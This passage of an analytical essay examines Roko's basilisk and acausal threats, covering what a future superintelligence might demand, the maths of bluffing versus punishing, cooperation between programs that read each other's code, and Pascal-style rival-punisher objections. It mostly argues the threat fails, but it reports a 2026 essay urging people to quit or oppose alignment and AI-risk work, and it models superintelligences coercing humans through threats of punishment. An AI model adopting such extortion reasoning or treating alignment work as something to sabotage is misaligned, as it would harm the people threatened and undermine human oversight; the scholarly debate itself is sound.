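A paperclip maximiser has simpler values and no scruples about torture. If it wants anything from people in its past, it probably wants them to help bring it into existence rather than make paperclips. Someone who spent their savings on paperclips might add a few million to the world. If the AI would eventually make 10³⁰ of them, raising its chance of existing by one in 10²⁰ would add ten billion on average.

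A paperclip maximiser would care less than Roko's AI about when it is built. If it expects to make paperclips at a steady rate for ten billion years, a one-year delay would reduce the total by one ten-billionth, and it would accept that delay for any larger proportional improvement in its chances of existing. But if another AI might arrive first and take all the resources, speed could matter more than anything else. Whether the paperclip maximiser wants people to hurry therefore depends on who else is close to building a superintelligence, which nobody can learn by studying its values.

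Presumably nobody would build a paperclip maximiser on purpose, so one would exist only by mistake. A present agent who wanted to help create one would have to know which mistake would produce it. Abandoning safety research might make mistakes more likely, but most mistakes would produce an AI with some other goal.

### Would almost any AI want to have been created?

Some people think a present agent can avoid these difficulties, because almost any superintelligence would want its own creation to have been more likely. The LessWrong user Horosphere made this claim in January 2026, after asking the site's readers for a strong reason to dismiss acausal threats. A later essay by the same user, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026), drops coherent extrapolated volition and considers any AI whose goals depend on its own existence. Whatever such an AI values, worlds with a superintelligence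 working towards it will usually contain more of it. If that is enough for a present agent to work out the demand, premise 3 can hold even if premise 2 fails.

In the January exchange, the questioner compared anticipating a superintelligence with predicting Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Nobody can foresee its exact moves, but anyone who knows the rules can tell that it will usually give up a pawn rather than its queen.

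The comparison relies on instrumental convergence, but the usual argument for self-preservation concerns only an agent's future. An AI has no similar reason to bring about its own creation, because it already exists by the time it can act.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* quotes a more careful version of this point from the LessWrong user tailcalled. An AI that starts out following causal decision theory might have good reason to turn itself into an agent that keeps acausal bargains, since others would then offer it better terms. But that reason applies only to bargains that begin after the change, so it doesn't cover one that would have had to begin before the AI existed.

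The essay accepts this if instrumental convergence is purely causal, but replies that an AI might care about the proportion of possible worlds in which it exists. Such an AI could treat its own decision as settling what people in those worlds predict, as someone facing Newcomb's predictor might. It could then act to promote its having been created.

This answer is coherent, but it adds two assumptions to the original claim: that the AI applies a logical decision theory to its own past, and that it cares about worlds other than its own. An AI that cares only about the paperclips in its own world already knows that it exists there. Having goals doesn't guarantee that an AI will satisfy either assumption, so a present agent who relies on them is again guessing about the particular AI.

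Some superintelligences might not even be glad that people created them when they did. One that followed humanity's extrapolated wishes could conclude that its builders had gambled recklessly, just as a passenger who gets home safely can still think the driver was too drunk to drive.

### Which AI counts as "it"?

A benevolent superintelligence also has no particular reason to prefer itself to another AI that would have looked after humanity equally well. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser should be indifferent between itself and any other AI that makes as many paperclips. So "it would want to exist" might mean that it wants this exact system to exist, or that it wants something with its values to exist.

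*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* allows the future agent to be an "equivalence class" of superintelligences, a group that counts as one agent in the argument. The size of the group changes what people would have to do. For example, suppose ten projects each have a 9% chance of building the first superintelligence, and there is a 10% chance that nobody ever builds one. A talented engineer then joins one of them, which raises that project's chance to 10%, lowers the other nine projects' combined chance from 81% to 80.5%, and lowers the chance that nobody succeeds to 9.5%.

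The engineer's decision raised the future agent's chance of existing by one percentage point if that agent is the first project's AI, and by half a point if it is whichever superintelligence comes first. The decision slightly reduced that chance if the agent is the second project's AI. Someone who knows only that the agent wants to exist therefore cannot tell whether it would approve of the decision.

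Widening the group avoids some of this, because general support for AI then helps whichever member is built. In the January exchange, the questioner suggested that a slightly altered superintelligence would still regard itself as the same being, as a person does after losing a brain cell. Another participant replied that if people can only alter the AI slightly, it has no reason to threaten them. The questioner answered that even a tiny change in probability would matter to the AI, because control of a whole universe would be at stake.

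A tiny change could matter that much. But the present agent has to know whether an action makes the change positive or negative, which is very hard to tell when the effects are small and indirect.

Horosphere later took the wide reading much further, suggesting that a superintelligence might prefer people to build it in a less "parochial" way, with fewer features peculiar to Earth. It would then better represent the AIs that evolved creatures on other planets might build, and those AIs could form a coalition that spared creators who had done this. Horosphere added that even if every superintelligence would eventually become less parochial, getting there might take valuable time, so builders could help by making it that way from the start. Horosphere had started with the idea that a superintelligence would want people to speed up its creation, but this later demand is about what kind of AI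 they build.

### What would count as helping

Two people have produced at least four versions of the demand:

| Source | What the future agent wants | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Roko | Humanity's extrapolated wishes | Give all disposable income to reducing existential risk |
| Roko's way out | Humanity's extrapolated wishes | Buy a lottery ticket and resolve to give away any winnings |
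| *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* | Any goal that depends on its existing | Speed up AI or, failing that, leave alignment research |
| Horosphere's later comments | The same, shared with AIs built elsewhere | Build a less parochial AI from the start |

Roko's demand is for people to fund alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The 2026 essay instead calls for frightened researchers to resign from that work. It also suggests that people without technical skills could work against efforts to warn others about superintelligence. Horosphere has since written that, because of this argument, they would not contribute to alignment even if they could.

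The difference arises partly because the two writers stipulated different values. Another reason is that when Roko was writing, funding safety and funding the AI's creation could look like the same act. His argument centred on the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hoped to build a safe superintelligence before anyone built a dangerous one, so a single donation could fund both safety and creation. Anyone who separates the two has to decide which one the future agent cares about.

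The 2026 essay's answer is not clearly right even for a superintelligence indifferent to people. Such an AI might be the product of a safety method that almost worked. If researchers had abandoned that method, their successors would have built a different AI. Faster progress might also cause an early accident that frightened governments into banning the technology. Safety work could have the opposite of the effect its funders intended, since making a company's systems more reliable also makes them easier to sell.

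The effects of favouring one project are also hard to predict. Money for a leading company might speed up its AI, or might alarm a competitor into doubling its spending. Knowing what a superintelligence values would not settle such questions, because the answers depend on companies, governments and accidents.

### Threats that the target cannot understand

In another LessWrong discussion, a user worried about an alien that controls a superintelligence and punishes simulated copies of people who disobey it. The user could not say what the alien wanted. It might want someone to order chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla because this would set off a long chain of events that made humanity's future AI slightly more to the alien's liking, but a different alien might want vanilla.

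A participant asked how this could count as blackmail when the victim doesn't know what the blackmailer wants, and how making such a threat could be rational. This is the *legibility objection*. A threat benefits the threatener by changing what the target does, so the threatener gains little by threatening a target who can't tell what would satisfy it.

Suppose that an acausal threat frightens 100 people. Forty of them do something that helps the future agent by one unit each, 35 do something that hinders it by one unit each, and 25 do nothing. The future agent gains 40 − 35 = 5 units. If everyone had understood the demand and obeyed it, the agent would have gained 100 units. If just three of the 40 helpers had guessed differently and hindered the agent instead, it would have ended up one unit worse off than if it had made no threat.

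The future agent also has people to punish here, which it would not if everyone obeyed. If the threat covers everyone who did not in fact help, the agent has to punish 60 people to gain 5 units. That is worth doing only if it loses less than a twelfth of a unit on each punishment.

The user who described the alien replied that aliens with very different final values would probably share some instrumental goals, so their demands would not be random and people could guess them better than chance. The January questioner similarly argued that uncertainty about what a superintelligence wants does not make the possibilities cancel out.

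They are right that some bias is enough to give the future agent a positive return. Here the return is five units, and 100 million frightened people who guessed in the same proportions would provide 5 million. If 90% of the 75 people who acted on the original threat had guessed correctly, it would have yielded 60 units. The objection is too strong if it means that an unclear demand is never worth making.

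However, people can infer very little from shared instrumental goals about what a superintelligence would demand of them. A teacher in Leeds who knows that it would want energy and computers still doesn't know whether to donate to a safety charity, buy shares in a chipmaker or do nothing. Stockfish's preference for its queen is easy to predict because the observer knows the rules of the game. A present agent is more like a schoolchild in 1985 who wants to make the future Stockfish as strong as possible. The child might help by studying chess, studying programming, writing a rival program or doing nothing.

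People's guesses are also unlikely to be independent. If most frightened people read the same essay and follow its advice, they will nearly all help or nearly all hinder. An error in that advice could turn a small expected gain into a large loss.

Shared advice might still make the threat work if, as the January questioner suggested, Roko's version is a *Schelling point*, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. Many people have heard of it, so a superintelligence might adopt the demand they already had in mind. It might even prefer a crude demand that people understood to a better one that they did not. Another participant doubted that humans have any idea what would stand out to a superintelligence.

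The punishment is the well-known part of the story, though the story's fame also makes "help it exist" more recognisable than an order about ice cream. People who know the story still disagree about whether helping means funding safety or abandoning it, so the future agent would have to pick one meaning and people would have to guess which.

An unclear demand reduces a frightened individual's incentive to help by less than it reduces the future agent's return. In the example, suppose again that the future agent punishes everyone who did not actually help. Doing nothing then leads to certain punishment, while trying to help leads to punishment in 35 cases out of 75. In the notation of the fifth premise, *r* − *s* is 1 − 35/75, or about 0.53, compared with 1 for a clear demand. The individual's incentive has therefore fallen by about half, while the future agent's return has fallen by 95%.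 That low return is a reason to doubt that any future agent would make the threat.

The future agent might instead punish only the people who hindered it. Doing nothing would then be safe, and the 35 people who guessed wrong would suffer because they had tried to obey. A superintelligence that wants to exist could adopt either rule, so a present agent who knew it had this desire would still not know whether to act.

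## Whether the threat would be carried out, and whether anyone now could tell

Roko's first critics objected that punishing people for past choices uses resources without changing those choices. This objection would stand even if a present agent knew what a superintelligence would value and demand. A punishment in 2060 cannot persuade anyone to donate in 2010, whereas fining a tax evader discourages other people from evading tax the next year.

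Yudkowsky called this the "most blatant obstacle" to Roko's argument in a 2014 Reddit thread that LessWrong's wiki quotes at length. He did not think it was enough to dismiss the threat. The objection assumes that an agent should count only the effects of its acts, and under that assumption the psychological twins should defect against each other. Anyone who thinks the twins should cooperate needs a different reason to dismiss the threat.

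In the story of Alice and Bob, a logical decision theory lets Bob count Alice's payment as a benefit of being an agent that punishes, but only because Alice read his code.

### The advantage of bluffing

In his own objection, Yudkowsky grants that a future agent might influence people in this way. The agent gains when people comply and loses something whenever it punishes, so its best outcome is for people to believe the threat while it spends nothing on punishing those who refuse. Yudkowsky compares this to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player convinces the other that they will cooperate if and only if the other does, and then defects.

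A superintelligence has a motive to punish only if people's compliance depends on whether it really would. A homeowner who puts up a "Beware of the dog" sign is in a similar position. If burglars judge only by the sign, getting a dog deters no more of them and adds the cost of its food. The homeowner needs a dog only if some burglars can tell whether there is one, perhaps because they listen for barking.

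Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could tell whether the threat would be carried out. He wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to become a suitable target, even on purpose. Two AIs with detailed knowledge of each other might manage it if both badly wanted to cooperate, but the target of a threat has no reason to help make it credible. This is partly why he advised people not to think about such threats in detail. He also mentioned other obstacles that he preferred not to publish, so readers can assess only the one he described.

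A participant in the January 2026 exchange on LessWrong made the same point about imagination. Someone may picture a superintelligence deciding to torture them, but they cannot tell whether the real one would do it or only let them think it would. The superintelligence would know this, and could skip the torture.

### When punishing pays

Yudkowsky gave no formula, but his argument is easy to write as one. Let *G* be what the future agent gains when a person complies, and *c* what it costs to punish a person who refuses. Let *p₁* be the chance that the person complies if the agent really would punish, and *p₀* the chance that they comply if it is bluffing. An agent that follows through gains *p₁G* on average and spends (1 − *p₁*)*c* on punishing refusers. A bluffer gains *p₀G* and spends nothing. Following through therefore pays only if

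(*p₁* − *p₀*)*G* > (1 − *p₁*)*c*.

(For a promised reward the condition is different, because the agent has to pay the people who comply.)

Suppose *G* = 100, *c* = 1 and *p₀* = 0.10. If *p₁* is also 0.10, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.9, so the agent should bluff. If *p₁* is 0.11, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.89, so the agent should punish.

This gives Roko's defenders some support. Nobody needs a perfect model of the superintelligence, because here it is enough for people to be one percentage point more likely to comply if it would carry out the threat than if it is bluffing. Newcomb's problem is similar, since one-boxing is worth more on average even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. But Yudkowsky is right that there has to be some difference. If people are equally likely to comply with a bluffer, the superintelligence gains nothing by following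 through, so doing so isn't worth even a small loss.

The difference has to be larger when punishing is expensive. Rearranging the inequality shows that *p₁* must exceed *p₀* by more than (1 − *p₀*) × *c*/(*G* + *c*). With *p₀* still at 0.10, this gives:

| *G* | *c* | *p₁* must exceed | Required difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10.9% | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 1 | 18.2% | 8.2 points |
| 1 | 1 | 55.0% | 45.0 points |
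| 1 | 10 | 91.8% | 81.8 points |

The ratio of *G* to *c* depends on what the superintelligence values. A paperclip maximiser that tortures a simulated person loses only some electricity and computing time. Roko's benevolent AI would also have to count the victim's suffering. If one donor's compliance did as much good as saving a life, and the torture were as bad as ten deaths, the last row would apply. The threat would then be worth carrying out only if donors with a 10% chance of complying with a bluffer had at least a 92% chance of complying with an AI that meant it.

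Confusion about the demand also makes punishing less worthwhile. In the earlier example, 40 people helped the future agent and 35 hindered it by mistake, so the average attempt to comply was worth only a fifteenth as much as a successful one. That would cut *G* from 100 to about 6.7 and raise the required difference from 0.9 to about 12 percentage points.

A superintelligence might try to make *c* very small. The April 2026 essay that revived Roko's argument suggests that it could do so by punishing people only in universes that have some rare, random feature. This would help if people could tell that it would do this. But an agent that punishes in one universe out of a million is even harder to distinguish from one that never punishes, so this approach is likely to reduce *p₁* − *p₀* as well.

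### Fear is not enough

A superintelligence has a motive to carry out its threat only if some people would comply with an agent that meant the threat and refuse one that didn't. Someone so frightened that they would comply whatever the superintelligence was really like has *p₁* = *p₀* = 1. They give it no motive to follow through, because a bluff works on them just as well. Someone who would never comply gives it no motive either.

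A worse punishment can therefore weaken the superintelligence's motive to carry it out. By the formula in premise 5, a person who thinks the punishment is 500 times as bad as complying should comply whenever refusal adds more than 0.2 percentage points to their risk of being punished. Suppose they think the superintelligence is 50% likely to follow through, and new evidence moves that estimate to 40% or 60%. They comply either way. The evidence would change their behaviour only if it lowered their estimate to around 0.2%.

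The April essay treats the large number of people disturbed by the argument as evidence that such a superintelligence would punish. But those people are reacting to a story on the internet that they would have read even if every future superintelligence were going to bluff, so their fear raises *p₁* and *p₀* together.

A superintelligence that likes punishing people is an exception. Its *c* is negative, so the inequality can hold even when nobody can tell whether it is bluffing. An AI that had inherited human resentment of free-riders might be like this. It would punish because it found punishing satisfying, and would need no exotic decision theory. But a present agent would have to predict its values very precisely to know that it had this trait and what it resented.

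### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied agents that have the knowledge Yudkowsky thought people lacked. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before choosing a move. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that language models can play such games by writing programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it.

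This knowledge makes cooperation possible in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot and traces the idea back to the 1980s. A player facing CliqueBot does best by submitting CliqueBot too. But CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself that has one extra comment in the code.

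Barasz and colleagues, who included Yudkowsky, wanted programs that could cooperate without being identical. Their FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. No opponent can take advantage of FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports putting the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, none of whom got it right at first without a hint. Most expected both programs to give up and defect. In fact they cooperate, for the following reason:

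1. Let *P* be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If there is a proof of *P*, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true. Anyone can see this from the code, so the proof system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement.
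4. So there is a proof of *P*. Each FairBot finds it, and both cooperate.

The 2014 paper mostly deals with ideal agents that can search proofs of any length. Critch extends the result to programs that stop searching after a set number of characters. These programs still cooperate if their limits are high enough, if they allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code, and if they always cooperate when they find a proof. They don't need to use the same programming language or have the same source code.

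Critch regards this as a challenge to causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers simultaneously. One cannot print "defect" while the other prints "cooperate", because a FairBot cooperates only if it has a valid proof that its opponent will. But a causal decision theorist may think that one FairBot would do better to defect while the other cooperates, since neither printout affects the other.

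Neither paper discusses threats from the future, but the same method would work for Alice. Suppose she leaves the money only if she can prove from Bob's code that he would punish her for keeping it. If he would, and the proof is short enough for her to find, she leaves the money. If he is bluffing, no such proof exists, so she keeps it. This gives *p₁* = 1 and *p₀* = 0, and the inequality reduces to *G* > 0. Bob should therefore be an agent that punishes, and he never has to do it because Alice leaves the money.

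So the mathematics does not rule out acausal threats. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out that full transparency creates many equilibria, including some much worse for the players than the ordinary outcome of the game. Agents that can read each other's code could therefore get stuck in a bad equilibrium.

The theorems assume conditions far from anyone's present situation. Barasz and colleagues call the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" artificial and say that their results have no direct implications for human beings. Alice must have the code Bob will actually run, and even then she might not find a proof. Barasz and colleagues show that any agent in the class they study that won't cooperate with a program that always defects will also fail to cooperate with some sufficiently slow-moving versions of FairBot. FairBot's rule fits on a few lines, whereas today's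 large AI models consist of billions of numbers with no readable rule for whom to punish.

### How little knowledge is enough

Agents can cooperate with much less information than a full copy of each other's code. *Translucent Players* (2016) considers people who might reveal their intentions, for example by their facial expression. In its prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses *c* and the other player gains *b*. Suppose a player expects the other to cooperate with probability β, but thinks that with probability α the other would notice a plan to defect and defect in return. Cooperating is worth β*b* − *c* and defecting is worth β(1 − α)*b*, so cooperating is better if αβ*b* > *c*. This resembles the condition for following through on a threat. A modest α can be enough, but if α is zero, the player should defect.

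In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program receives only a number that measures how different it is from its opponent. Suppose that a program loses 1 point by cooperating and its opponent gains 3. Each program has a threshold and cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two programs' thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1.

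If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If one player lowers their threshold to 0.9, their program cooperates only 80% of the time, and they gain 0.2 points on average. But the gap between the thresholds is now 0.1, so the other program cooperates only 90% of the time, and the first player loses 0.3 points. Neither player benefits from lowering their threshold, even though the signal is noisy and reveals almost nothing about how either program works.

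In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give each program probabilities for which opponent it faces. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs with more accurate information could sustain more cooperation. If a program receives the same probabilities whatever opponent it faces, it is effectively playing the ordinary game, in which both sides defect. The similarity paper proves the corresponding result for a difference score that never changes.

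These results support the view that a rough model can be enough, but in each of them the information comes from the opponent's actual program. The similarity paper suggests that a trusted mediator might supply it, or that the programs might see that they came from the same code base. A person today has no mediator who has inspected a future superintelligence and shares no code base with it.

### Whether a rough idea of a superintelligence would do

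The January questioner replied to Yudkowsky that a detailed model might not be necessary. The questioner recalled him suggesting that it might be rational to cooperate with a paperclip maximiser from another universe in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. If minds that different can know enough about each other to trade, perhaps a human can know enough about a superintelligence for a threat to work.

That suggestion gives the reply only limited support. Whether the human should cooperate still depends on how well each side can predict the other, and both would benefit if they could predict each other. A threatened person would be better off if the threatener knew that the person could not tell a real threat from a bluff.

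The April essay extends the reply by arguing that most of what goes on in a superintelligence's mind has nothing to do with whether to torture a particular human. The relevant part is a short argument that it should punish, because people who worked out that it would punish them would be more likely to help create it. A human can follow that argument as well as a superintelligence can. The essay groups all the minds that follow it into a class and treats the decision as one that the whole class makes at once.

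Someone can reasonably predict what a mind will do while leaving out most of it, if they know that the part they keep determines the outcome. A shopper who knows the overdraft limit can predict that a bank's computer will reject a payment without understanding the rest of its software, but the shopper has to know that no other rule overrides the limit. Likewise, a person who understands the short argument for punishing still has to know whether a superintelligence would act on it. The superintelligence could follow the same argument, notice that humans can't tell whether it means the threat, and decide not to carry it out.

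The essay considers a similar objection, in which a superintelligence reasons its way to punishing inside a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignores the conclusion. It answers that if the superintelligence can rightly discard the argument, the human was mistaken to find it convincing. That is true, but the human still needs to know whether a superintelligence would discard the argument, which they couldn't tell in the first place.

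Someone who guesses that 6288 + 1048 is "about seven thousand" is a crude version of the second calculator in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. The guess would change if the sum were 20,000, but not if it were 7337. A human's picture of a superintelligence might similarly reflect some large facts, such as whether it wants resources. But someone with only a rough picture is unlikely to be able to tell an agent that would punish from one that would bluff, because the two can have the same values, make the same demand and follow nearly all of the same reasoning.

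The questioner also worried that a superintelligence would have plenty of computing power to reconstruct the thoughts of people who had considered the threat. This could help it find out who was sensitive to the difference, but it can't make them more sensitive than they were. The thoughts of people in 2026 can't contain information about the superintelligence that those people had no way of getting.

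*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post for LessWrong readers who find such threats frightening, says that a specific, conditional deal with an AI would require simulating it in great detail, for which its author would want at least a planet-sized brain. The post then quotes Critch's view that simulations are an inefficient way to reach such agreements and that short arguments or formal proofs would work better, which makes the planet-sized brain seem less necessary. But even a short proof about what a program will do has to start from facts about the program.

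One reader of that post agrees that these threats probably don't work between humans and AIs, but worries about what will happen once advanced AI exists. The reader has a point, because an advanced AI might be able to inspect another AI's code or predict the code of its successor. The difference between *p₁* and *p₀* could then be large. Yudkowsky's argument is about what people can know today, so it doesn't apply to every agent that might face such a threat.

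People can be too confident that they are not sensitive to the difference. A participant in the January exchange recalled someone asking Nate Soares, the co-author of functional decision theory, whether the chance that a superintelligence would punish them could be below one in 10²⁴. He reportedly answered, "Flatly: yes." The argument is a good reason to expect a bluff, but that much confidence is hard to justify, since the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is surely greater than one in 10²⁴.

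### Which decision theory it would follow

Even if some people could tell a bluff from a real threat, that would give many superintelligences no reason to carry out the threat. A causal decision theorist treats past compliance as fixed, so it always takes *p₁* to equal *p₀*. An evidential decision theorist would usually reach the same conclusion. It considers what its choice would be evidence for, but by the time it acts it can probably look up who complied, so its choice would provide no further evidence about them.

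The superintelligence would punish people for the sake of past compliance only if it followed something like functional or updateless decision theory. If a present agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it will, the probability they give to this kind of punishment can't be more than 20%, and it will be much lower if few people are sensitive enough to the threat to be worth punishing.

Even if every capable AI ends up with a theory of this kind, as some people expect, one that got there by giving up causal decision theory would bind itself only to bargains that begin after the change, as tailcalled points out. The same applies to punishment. Suppose the AI rewrites itself at noon. People who inspect its code later will see the new version, so committing to carry out threats against them can have useful effects. But people who formed their opinion of it before noon, including everyone who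 worries about Roko's argument today, did so regardless of what it does now, so the rewritten AI would have no commitment to punish them.

The January questioner answered that an AI might already have learned timeless decision theory before it became superintelligent, and would then have no reason to abandon it. Tailcalled replied that an AI can learn about a theory without adopting it. The questioner also expected agents that follow timeless theories to win more often and so to be selected. That may be true of commitments that other agents can observe and respond to during training. But training can't directly reward an AI for punishing people who refused before the training began, because the punishment can't change what they did. A habit of carrying out threats might still generalise too far, much as people hold grudges against the dead.

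A causal decision theorist might still punish in one case, if it thought it might be a simulation. Neal argued that a participant in Newcomb's problem who might be the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to take one box. In the story of Alice and Bob, Alice is the predictor, so Bob might wonder whether he exists only in her head. If he does, deciding to punish her would cause the real Alice to pay. But a superintelligence could easily check whether it existed only in a human's imagination, for example by multiplying two 100-digit numbers.

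## Rival superintelligences with opposite demands

Suppose a present agent somehow knows that a paperclip maximiser would punish everyone who failed to help create it. Helping might still be unsafe, because a thumbtack maximiser could punish everyone who helped. It would have a reason to discourage that help, which makes its own creation less likely. The *rival-punisher objection* is that for every future agent that would punish refusal, another might punish compliance. The objection concerns *s* in premise 5, the probability that someone suffers the punishment after complying.

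Several participants in a January 2026 exchange on LessWrong raised this objection. One described two AIs that both want to exist and hate each other. Another asked why nobody worries about an AI that tortures people for wasting time on these ideas, or hopes for one that gives them coupons for unlimited ice cream. The person who started the exchange agreed that such AIs were possible but denied that they were all equally probable. Philosophers have debated almost the same point about gods since the eighteenth century.

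### Pascal's other gods

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is rational to bet on God's existence even if God probably does not exist. Believing requires only a finite sacrifice, and a believer who turns out to be right gains infinite happiness. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so Pascal concluded that belief is the better bet however small that probability is.

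In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, Alan Hájek quotes Denis Diderot's 1746 reply: "An Imam could reason just as well this way." J. L. Mackie later pointed out that the only church that can save anyone might be the Anabaptists', the Mormons' or that of the worshippers of Odin. James Cargile showed that more rivals are easy to invent, since for any real number there could be a god who prefers contemplating that number to doing anything else. The objection is that Pascal begs the question, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*.

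Rival gods are a problem only if their demands conflict. Hájek writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* that a believer need not know God's favourite number if God saves everyone whose faith is otherwise adequate. The difficult case is Michael Martin's "perverse master", a god who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards those who don't. The thumbtack maximiser is a less perverse version, since it punishes people for backing a rival.

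Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, asks how probable a god who saves only sceptics has to be to defeat the wager. Many critics of Pascal have held that any probability above zero is enough, because disbelief would then also have infinite expected value and the wager would end in a tie. Duncan calls this the ambitious version of the objection and thinks it fails.

His argument compares two lottery tickets, Safe Bet and Long Shot. Someone draws a marble from an urn of 999,999 black marbles and one white one. Safe Bet wins if the marble is black, and Long Shot wins if it is white. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected value, yet calling them equally good would be absurd. Any repair to decision theory that favours Safe Bet will also favour the more likely god.

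Philosophers have proposed several such repairs. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) analyses the many-gods objection using infinite utilities that still get smaller when multiplied by a probability. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers call the objection a formal rather than a substantive problem for the wager. Duncan replaces infinity with *H*, a finite number as large as anyone likes. Belief is then better than disbelief only if the Christian god's probability exceeds the sceptic-favouring god's by more than *f*/*H*, where *f* is the difference the choice makes to a person's life on Earth. If the probabilities were 0.00002 and 0.00001, belief would be far better.

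### How close to symmetrical is close enough?

The same calculation works for AIs. Let *p* be the chance of an AI that punishes refusal, *q* the chance of one that punishes compliance, *L* the loss that either would inflict and *k* the cost of complying. Refusing costs *pL* on average, and complying costs *qL* + *k*. Complying is therefore better only if

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *k*.

This is the inequality from premise 5, with the two risks now attributed to two kinds of AI. Suppose that *p* is one in a million, or 0.000001, that *L* is 1,000,000,000 and that *k* is 10. The best choice then depends on *q*:

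| *q* | (*p* − *q*)*L* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | Comply |
| 0.0000005 | 500 | Comply |
| 0.0000009 | 100 | Comply |
| 0.00000099 | 10 | Neither |
| 0.000001 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0.0000011 | −100 | Refuse |

In the third row, the rival is 90% as likely as the AI it opposes, and complying is still clearly better. With these numbers, rivals remove the incentive to comply only if they are at least 99% as likely. Rough equality between the two dangers is therefore not enough to justify ignoring both.

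Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), makes a similar mistake about whether to build AI at all. A superintelligence might destroy humanity, but humanity might also die out without one to save it. Leben treats both outcomes as infinite losses and claims that they cancel out as long as both are plausible. That would leave only the ordinary benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty, so he concludes that people should build it. But infinity minus infinity is undefined, as Hájek notes, and large finite losses cancel only if their probabilities match. If building AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone and not building it had a 1% chance, the two risks would not cancel.

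The objection can still hold, though, because complying is only better if somebody can estimate the difference between *p* and *q*. In the third row, the gain of 100 is 1,000 minus 900. If the present agent has underestimated *q* by 10%, the true value of *q* is 0.000001 and the gain disappears. Swapping the values of *p* and *q* would turn the gain of 100 into a loss of 100, in addition to the 10 lost by complying.

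A present agent who had no idea which of these two cases was real would gain nothing on average by complying, and should refuse, which saves the 10. But anyone more than 55% confident that an AI would be more likely to punish refusal than compliance should comply. So the dispute over whether *p* is larger than *q* matters a lot, even if the difference is tiny.

The two punishments might also not be equally bad. Hájek has worried that religious sects could get into a bidding war, each claiming that its god offers a better heaven than the last. AIs could similarly threaten worse and worse torture. A thumbtack maximiser that was a tenth as likely as its rival would offset the rival's threat by threatening a punishment ten times as bad, provided that people had as much reason to believe it.

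### Expecting some superintelligence to exist

The questioner argued that Roko's threat differs from an ordinary Pascalian one because people expect someone to build a superintelligence. Nobody has comparable grounds for expecting a god who prefers contemplating the number 7.

This is a good reason to raise *p*, but also to raise *q*. If the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence doubled and nothing else changed, both probabilities would double, and the gain from complying in the example would rise from 100 to 200. If *q* were larger than *p*, complying would produce a loss, and that loss would double.

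Reasons to expect a bluff favour refusing. People are no better at telling whether a thumbtack maximiser is serious than whether a paperclip maximiser is. If, for this reason, only one in twenty AIs of either type would carry out its threat, both probabilities fall to a twentieth of their original values, the gain from complying falls to 5, and refusing is better. A defender of Roko's argument could then be right that *p* is larger than *q* and still be wrong to comply.

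The participants' guesses differed widely. The questioner thought that responding to the threat changed the probability of something significant happening to them by more than one in 1,000. Another participant put the figure at around one in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100. With the values of *L* and *k* above, complying is worth more than a million units by the questioner's guess and about 0.1 by the other participant's. Even at the top of the second participant's range, complying would be barely worthwhile.

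### Old traditions and famous stories

Once probabilities matter, Pascal's defenders have to show that his God is more likely than the rival gods. Jeff Jordan dismisses the strangest rivals because no tradition supports them. James Franklin argues that Pascal was writing for men in the Paris of 1660 who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka replies that such men knew about Islam, Judaism, Greek and Roman paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and knew that people could think of other religions.

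A religious tradition's writings make its god somewhat more likely to exist, because people would probably have written about a god who revealed himself to them. Duncan considers the New Testament extremely weak evidence for a god who saves only Christians, but he allows that it may be slightly better than the evidence for a god who saves only sceptics, about whom there is no scripture.

No superintelligence inspired Roko's argument or the tradition that has grown around it. People would have the same story whichever AI someone later built, so the story is not evidence about which AI to expect. The one possible exception is an AI that takes its goals from stories about AI, but the writing about Roko's argument also includes objections, among them many descriptions of AIs that punish compliance.

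The January questioner used fame differently, suggesting that Roko's version is a Schelling point because far more people have heard of an AI that punishes refusal than of its rival. Another participant objected that fame among humans would have almost no effect on which AI came to exist. The questioner agreed, but said that it could affect what the AI chose to do.

The probability *p* depends both on what kind of AI people build and on whether such an AI would punish refusal. A story could affect the second without affecting the first. But a famous story frightens people equally whether or not the real AI would carry out its threat, so the story gives the AI no reason to carry it out.

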